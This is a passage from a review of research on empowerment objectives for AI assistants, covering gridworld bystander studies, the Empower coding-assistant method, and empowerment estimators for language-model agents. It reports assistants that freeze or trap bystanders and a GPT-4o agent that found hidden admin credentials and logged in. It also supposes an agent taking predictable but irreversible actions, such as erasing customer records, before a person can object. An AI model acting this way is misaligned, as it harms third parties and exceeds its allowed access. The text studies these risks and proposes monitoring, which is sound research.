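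Because imitation can reproduce some typical human mistakes, this test is more realistic than one with a perfect planner. However, Myers and colleagues didn't measure how their assistant's advantage changed with the person's error rate or with randomness in the kitchen. They also acknowledge that they didn't test it with real people.

### What happens to bystanders

An assistant that helps one person may get in the way of another. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) studied this in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, using Disempower-Grid, a set of small worlds with a user, a bystander and an assistant. The user and the bystander each walk to a goal by the shortest route, and a new goal appears whenever they reach one. The assistant's reward depends only on the user.

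The experiment used 400 random layouts on a five-by-five grid, 100 for each of four kinds of assistant. In every layout, one assistant was trained to maximise the user's empowerment and another to infer the user's goal. The bystander counted as disempowered if its total empowerment over an episode was lower than with an assistant that acted at random.

| What the assistant can do | Bystander disempowered: empowerment assistant | Bystander disempowered: goal-inference assistant |
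|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Yang and colleagues conclude that disempowerment is a general phenomenon, but their definition counts any decrease, however small. An assistant with no systematic effect on the bystander would meet that definition by chance in about half of the layouts, and most of the rates in the table are near or below that level. The clearest evidence of harm is the 96% rate for the goal-inference assistant that can freeze people. The difference between the two objectives is also convincing for the two most capable assistants, because both objectives were tested on the same layouts.

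Yang and colleagues examined the layouts with the most disempowerment. The assistant that could only push boxes sometimes ended up on the bystander's goal. The assistant that could also pull boxes sometimes built a narrow passage and stood in it. The assistant that could move any box left a bystander trapped in a corner because the user's goal never appeared there. In each case the bystander had fewer places to go and so fewer possible outcomes. None of these examples involves the assisted user becoming so unpredictable that the bystander's actions had less reliable results.

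Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inference assistant freezes the bystander to remove noise, because it treats the bystander's movements as noise that interferes with the user's goal. The empowerment assistant already models those movements as random, so in their view it has less reason to freeze the bystander.

However, noise lowers empowerment even when it is expected. Suppose a user can stay put or leave through the left or right door, but a wandering bystander blocks the right door half of the time. The user's empowerment is log₂ 2.25 = 1.17 bits. If the assistant freezes the bystander away from the door, it rises to log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits. An empowerment assistant could therefore have a strong reason to freeze people. It may have frozen them less often in these grids because the user and the bystander seldom got in each other's way, or because of how the study estimated empowerment.

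Yang and colleagues define empowerment under the policies that everyone actually follows, but their estimation algorithm tries each possible first action and then lets all the agents, including the assistant, move at random for two more steps. On open ground with four possible moves, this gives 0.62 bits, compared with 4 bits for an agent that chooses all three moves. The calculation also misses distant threats. If the assistant would always step in front of the bystander, the bystander's score falls only once the assistant is close enough to be in the way.

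The algorithm treats everyone else as a source of random noise, whether or not they have an assistant, so it can't show whether help makes a user's behaviour harder or easier for a bystander to predict. To test that, researchers would have to compare the bystander's H(S′ | A) with and without the user's assistant, using the user's real policy. The bystander would also have to be able to adapt, unlike the simulated one.

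Yang and colleagues added the bystander's empowerment to the assistant's reward in 106 further layouts where an ordinary empowerment assistant had disempowered the bystander. This raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of the layouts and made no significant difference in the rest. The bystander earned more reward, but the user earned less. Someone still has to decide how much weight to give each person, and with many bystanders the assistant would need to know what each of them can do.

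### Noise and danger that vary from place to place

As of October 2026, no published experiment seems to have tested an assistant that maximises a person's empowerment in an environment where noise or danger is deliberately varied from state to state. Du and colleagues acknowledge that their proxy is sensitive to differences in noise between states. A referee asked them for environments with hazards, but the later studies didn't include such a test.

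Some recent work comes close. *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment* (2025) compares grids where an agent slips 10% or 20% of the time, but the slip rate is the same throughout each grid and the agent has no assistant. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) take as an axiom that a person has more power if success shifts from less attainable goals to more attainable ones. Combined with their other axioms, this means the exponent ζ in their measure of power must be above 1, so their assistant would prefer reliable outcomes. The paper is theoretical and leaves experiments to a companion paper.

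A simple test would let an assistant open one of two doors for a person with four possible actions. One door leads to a firm floor of two by two cells, where each action takes the person to a different cell. The other leads to an icy floor of four by four cells, where the person slides to a random cell whatever they do. The table gives the one-step scores if the person uses all four actions equally often.

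| Score | Firm floor | Icy floor |
|---|---|---|
| Empowerment | 2 bits | 0 bits |
| Effective empowerment | 2 bits | 0 bits |
| Entropic choice | 2 bits | 4 bits |
| Immediate choice | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Variance of each coordinate | 0.25 | 1.25 |

An assistant using entropic choice or the variance proxy would send the person onto the ice, and one using immediate choice would be indifferent. All the scores except variance agree on the firm floor, so experiments in predictable worlds can't distinguish them.

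Danger needs a separate test because even a correct measure of control can be higher in a dangerous place. Suppose the second door leads instead to the dangerous place from the earlier calculations, where the person has eight actions with different outcomes instead of four, but each action carries a 25% chance of death. Its one-step empowerment (2.25 bits) and entropic choice (3.06 bits) are both higher than the firm floor's. The assistant's choice again depends on its discount factor. Franzmeyer and colleagues tried factors of 0.1 and 0.7 in their grids. An assistant maximising discounted entropic choice would open the dangerous room at 0.1 and the safe one at 0.7, where the safe room's total is 6.7 bits and the dangerous room's is 6.4.

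Lunar Lander and the game of tag contain hazards, but neither was a test of this kind. In Lunar Lander, the task reward already penalized crashes. In tag, before the helpers arrived, the leader had already learned to flee. When caught, it lost points but could still act.

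## Language-model assistants

A coding assistant suggests how a program might continue, and the programmer accepts the suggestion or types something else. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) trained such an assistant to increase the programmer's empowerment. To their knowledge, they were the first to train language-model agents this way.

### From states to text

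A language model is a program that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the text so far. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰ texts of 100 tokens, so nobody can list the states or count the outcomes.

The text editor has almost no noise. Each key produces the same character every time, so a keyboard with 100 keys has a capacity of 6.64 bits per keystroke at every point in every document. An assistant can't use this constant value to decide when to help. The programmer is the main source of unpredictability, so Ellis and colleagues use effective empowerment, which depends on what the programmer is likely to type.

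Users of coding assistants often accept a large block of code and then have to repair the part where the assistant assumed the wrong thing. A better assistant would write the routine code and stop before the programmer has a decision to make.

### Stopping at a surprise

Their method, called Empower, needs only a collection of existing programs:

1. Cut a program at a random point.
2. Use a language model to calculate the probability p of each token that follows, given the text before it.
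3. Add up the surprise, −log₂ p, from one token to the next.
4. Keep the longest continuation whose total surprise is below a threshold η.
5. Train the assistant to write that continuation when it sees the text before the cut.

With η = 0.32, the value used in the simulations, the continuation must have a joint probability above 80%. Suppose the next four tokens have probabilities of 0.99, 0.98, 0.95 and 0.3. The first three add up to 0.12 bits of surprise, and the fourth would raise the total to 1.85 bits, so the assistant learns to write three tokens and leave the fourth to the programmer.

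Because the method adds up surprise across tokens, it can also stop where there is no decision to make. If every token has a probability of 0.99, the total passes 0.32 bits after 22 tokens.

No one has to rate suggestions, since the programs contain what their writers typed next. In the experiments, though, the writers were language models. The training set had 4,138 competitive programming problems, each with one attempted solution, not necessarily correct, by Google's Gemma-3-27B.

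### How surprise stands in for empowerment

If A is the programmer's next token and S₊ is the future text, effective empowerment at a given point is

I(A; S₊) = H(A) − H(A | S₊) ≤ H(A),

where every term is conditional on the text so far. Ellis and colleagues use the upper bound, H(A), and estimate it from a single sample, the surprise of the token that the programmer actually typed. They call this a rough approximation. They also set the discount factor to zero, so the future is only the next state.

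The bound is exact if nobody deletes anything, because the next state of the document then contains the token, so H(A | S₊) is zero and effective empowerment equals H(A). But the score then depends only on how unpredictable the programmer is. It is the same quantity as Franzmeyer and colleagues' immediate choice, which is highest for a person who picks at random because nothing they do matters.

Estimating entropy from a single sample is a bigger source of error. If programmers choose one option 90% of the time, the entropy is 0.47 bits, but the surprise is 0.15 bits when the programmer took the usual option and 3.3 bits when they didn't. So two training programs that are identical up to the cut can teach the assistant to continue in one case and stop in the other.

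### A simulated programmer

Ellis and colleagues first tested the method with a language model as the programmer, on 554 problems from LiveCodeBench, a regularly updated collection of competitive programming problems. In each of up to 50 rounds, the simulated programmer accepted or rejected a suggestion and then added up to ten tokens of its own. It could not change earlier code, so any mistake it accepted stayed in the program. The table gives the percentage of problems for which the final program passed every test.

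| Assistant | Simulated programmer | Empower | Fine-tuned on the next 20 tokens | Untrained, at most 10 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Gemma | 17.8 | 8.6 | 9.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma | 17.6 | 7.0 | 6.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | Gemma | 17.0 | 8.8 | 6.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.3-70B | 21.8 | 16.7 | 19.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.3-70B | 28.2 | 9.7 | 15.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | Llama-3.3-70B | 24.9 | 14.5 | 17.4 |

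Ellis and colleagues report in their abstract that Empower raised the success rate by an average of 192% over a fine-tuned baseline, but their detailed results don't match that average. Compared with the assistant fine-tuned on the next 20 tokens, the average increase is about 117% with Gemma as the programmer and 98% with Llama. The closest figure to 192% is the 191% increase for a single pairing, the Llama assistant with the Llama programmer.

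Doubling the success rate would still be a large effect, but the fine-tuned baseline was weak. With the Llama programmer, it did worse than the untrained assistant in all three cases. The smallest gain over an untrained assistant, from 19.8% to 21.8%, is about one standard error. Ellis and colleagues also don't report any run with the simulated programmer working alone, so the results don't show how much any of these assistants helped.

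Where the assistant stops seems to matter. With the Llama programmer, Ellis and colleagues also fine-tuned on continuations of random length, from 1 to 30 tokens. The Llama assistant trained this way reached only 11.2%, compared with 28.2% for Empower.

### Eighteen real programmers

In the user study, 18 people each worked on one of two Python problems, such as simulating a player walking on a grid with lava. They spent 25 minutes without an assistant and then 15 minutes with each of two assistants, in random order. Neither they nor the researchers knew which assistant was in use.

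The comparison was between an assistant using Llama-3.1-8B trained with Empower at η = 4 and one using the same model without fine-tuning, which was limited to 20 tokens per suggestion. A pilot study had favoured these two versions.

| Measure | Empower | Untrained | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would enjoy using more | 78% | 22% | 0.015 |
| More relevant suggestions | 61% | 39% | 0.24 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% | 0.0002 |
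| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 | 0.012 |
| Suggestions per person | 208 | 333 | not given |
| Characters per suggestion | 43.6 | 82.2 | not given |

Of the 18 people, 14 had this preference. The p-value matches a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give 0.03, so the result is reasonably good evidence for such a small study.

The other measures are harder to interpret. The acceptance rate was 31% higher in relative terms, but the Empower assistant made far fewer suggestions, so each person accepted about 17 suggestions from it and 21 from the untrained assistant. The very low p-value is roughly what results from treating the nearly 10,000 suggestions as independent, although only 18 people received them. The Empower suggestions were also about half as long. If the accepted ones were of average length, people deleted 22% of the accepted text with Empower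 and 16% with the untrained assistant.

People evidently liked an assistant that interrupted them less and wrote less at a time. The study can't show whether they would have liked an equally brief assistant that stopped at random places. Ellis and colleagues also don't report whether participants solved more of the problems.

### Decisions, wording and ignorance

A programmer may be unpredictable for several reasons, and only some involve control. Suppose a programmer is writing a function that closes a customer's account. The code can either erase the customer's record or mark it as inactive, and the model considers both equally likely. Then the programmer names a variable that holds the date, and four names are equally common. Finally, the code has to call the company's own billing function. The model has never seen that function's name and gives it a probability of 1%.

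We assume that each of these takes one token and that everything in between is fully predictable. The table shows what Empower would train the assistant to do.

| Next token | Surprise (bits) | Influence on what the program does (bits) | η = 0.32 | η = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erase or deactivate | 1 | 1 | Leave to the human | Write |
| Variable name | 2 | 0 | Leave to the human | Write |
| Company's billing function | 6.64 | 0 | Leave to the human | Leave to the human |

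With the strict threshold, the assistant leaves all three to the programmer. With the threshold from the user study, it writes the first two, because their total surprise is only three bits, and stops at the third. The assistant therefore proposes whether to erase the customer's record, and the programmer types a function name that they had no choice about.

Stopping at the billing function is still sensible, because the programmer knows the name and the assistant would probably get it wrong. This reason is unrelated to empowerment and may explain much of the method's success. An assistant that stops when it is unsure will make fewer bad suggestions, whatever the source of its uncertainty. Ellis and colleagues even add to that uncertainty by withholding the programming problem from the model that calculates the probabilities, so text that the problem dictates, such as the required output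 format, can look like a free choice.

The opposite error is more dangerous. If 97% of programmers would erase the record without asking the customer to confirm, the surprise is 0.04 bits, so the assistant writes the code that does this at either threshold, although a careful programmer might want to think about the decision. In an editor, the programmer can still reject the suggestion. But Ellis and colleagues also propose agents that predict when a person would take an action and take it for them. Such an agent could take a predictable but irreversible action before the person could make an exception.

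Ruiz-Serra and colleagues give a formula that separates the first two cases. They split the information in a person's actions about what happens into the part that reveals the person's goal and a remainder they call goal-blind influence. If the programmer's goal determines whether to erase the record and the variable name is arbitrary, the goal accounts for one bit and goal-blind influence for two. Maximising capacity can favour the arbitrary part. In one example, seven switches that are irrelevant to all four of a person's goals have a capacity of 9 bits over three steps, while an interface that lets the person attain any of the goals has a capacity of 3.70 bits.

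A coding assistant could approximate this distinction by generating several continuations, running them, and grouping those that behave the same way. The four variable names would form one group, with zero entropy, and the two ways of closing an account would form two groups, with one bit of entropy. Access to the company's code would remove the uncertainty about the billing function. Neither step would reveal that a predictable choice is important, because that requires some judgement about consequences.

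### Measuring a language model's own influence

*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) also measured effective empowerment in text, but for the language model instead of a person. The aim was to assess agents that browse websites or call software tools, without a hand-written goal and scoring rule for every task.

Their estimator, EELMA, takes recorded runs and looks at what the agent observed (o), what it did (a), and what it observed at a random later time (o₊). A text encoder turns each into a short list of numbers. Like the ESR method, EELMA then trains two scoring functions to recognise the real later observation, one that sees only o and one that also sees a. The estimate is

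E ≈ average of [score(o, a, o₊) − score(o, o₊)],

which approximates the logarithm of P(o₊ | o, a)/P(o₊ | o).

Each score comes from a variational lower bound on mutual information, but the difference between two lower bounds is not itself a bound and can be too high or too low. Some estimates in the paper are negative, although true mutual information never is. Song and colleagues could also calculate exact values in text versions of a grid world and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, where the rank correlation between estimated and exact values was 0.80 to 0.94.

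A test on WebArena, a set of imitation websites where agents carry out realistic tasks, compared four models from 2024 and 2025: GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o, o3 and Qwen2.5-32B. Empowerment had a correlation of 0.83 to 0.94 with average discounted reward on three of the four kinds of website and no relationship with it on the shopping site, but each of these results rests on only four models. Across all 16 combinations of model and site, the correlation was 0.39, which is not statistically significant with so few points. Simpler measures, such as the variety of pages visited, correlated even less with reward.

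Because of discounting, finishing faster also raises empowerment. On the Reddit tasks, o3 succeeded more often than GPT-4o (17% compared with 14%), but it took longer and had lower empowerment (0.39 bits compared with 0.71).

### Random replies and echoed mistakes

A random advertisement that appears whatever the agent does adds nothing to the estimate. Random wording is harder to handle, because a method that counts distinct texts treats "The agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2" as different even though they describe the same state. Song and colleagues tested this by having a small language model rephrase every observation. In the grid world, EELMA's estimates hardly changed. The results for the Tower of Hanoi are hard to reconcile. One comparison gives a typical error of 0.127 bits with rephrased text, while another shows the average estimate falling from 0.22 to 0.03 bits, when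 the exact value was 0.30. Some of the rephrased descriptions were garbled, so they may have lost information about the state.

An agent's own randomness can raise its empowerment score. τ-bench tests agents on customer-service tasks that require calls to software tools. For three sizes of the Qwen2.5 model, empowerment rose with size and reward on the airline tasks (0.59, 0.71 and 0.74 bits). On the retail tasks, where the models succeeded only 3% to 7% of the time, smaller models had higher empowerment. They invented many different invalid calls and got many different error messages back.

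Each of these replies depends on what the agent did, so they don't count as noise when computing mutual information. Suppose an agent picks one of 16 non-existent functions at random and the error message repeats its name. The action then carries four bits of information about the reply. If an agent always makes the one correct call, its action carries zero bits. Even a perfectly accurate estimator can therefore rank the incompetent agent higher, for the same reason that arbitrary variable names look like decisions.

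### Monitoring in use

Song and colleagues suggest using the score to notice when an agent gains access to something important. In one test, they hid the login details for a shop's administration page on another page. GPT-4o found them and logged in during 137 of 182 runs. The estimated empowerment of typing a valid username or password averaged 0.27 bits, compared with −0.09 for invalid ones. Song and colleagues also propose, but did not try, tracking an agent's influence in deployment and using EELMA as a training objective.

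Ruiz-Serra and colleagues propose a lower bound on how much a person's interactions reveal about their goal, as a way to monitor what a system's users can still achieve. The bound is calculated from only the share of interactions in which people attain their goal and the average number of candidate goals that each interaction satisfies. With 16 candidate goals and an average of one satisfied per interaction, a 90% success rate means that interactions reveal at least 3.1 bits about the goal, and a 50% rate means at least 1.05 bits. The calculation requires someone to label what each person wanted, a step that empowerment was meant to avoid.

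*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) addresses the importance of decisions more directly. The researchers wrote scoring rules for six behaviours, including asking clarifying questions and leaving important life decisions to the user, and had a language model apply them to the answers of 25 assistants. Overall support for human agency was low to moderate. Unlike predictive entropy, the test can penalise an assistant for making an important decision for the user, even a predictable one, though it doesn't calculate mutual information.

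As of October 2026, no developer appears to have described training or monitoring a deployed assistant with an empowerment score. Some recent work uses the mathematics of empowerment for other purposes. For example, *Learning to Zoom Efficiently with a Contrastive Curriculum* (2026) uses a reward inspired by mutual information to make a model explore a tool that enlarges parts of an image. The setup involves no person whose control the reward could increase.

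A deployed assistant would also meet people who don't want it to hand every decision back to them. In *The Role of LLMs in Collaborative Software Design* (2026), three pairs of designers tried to hand an entire design decision to a language model. One pair adopted the model's recommendation of React Native, a framework for building mobile apps.
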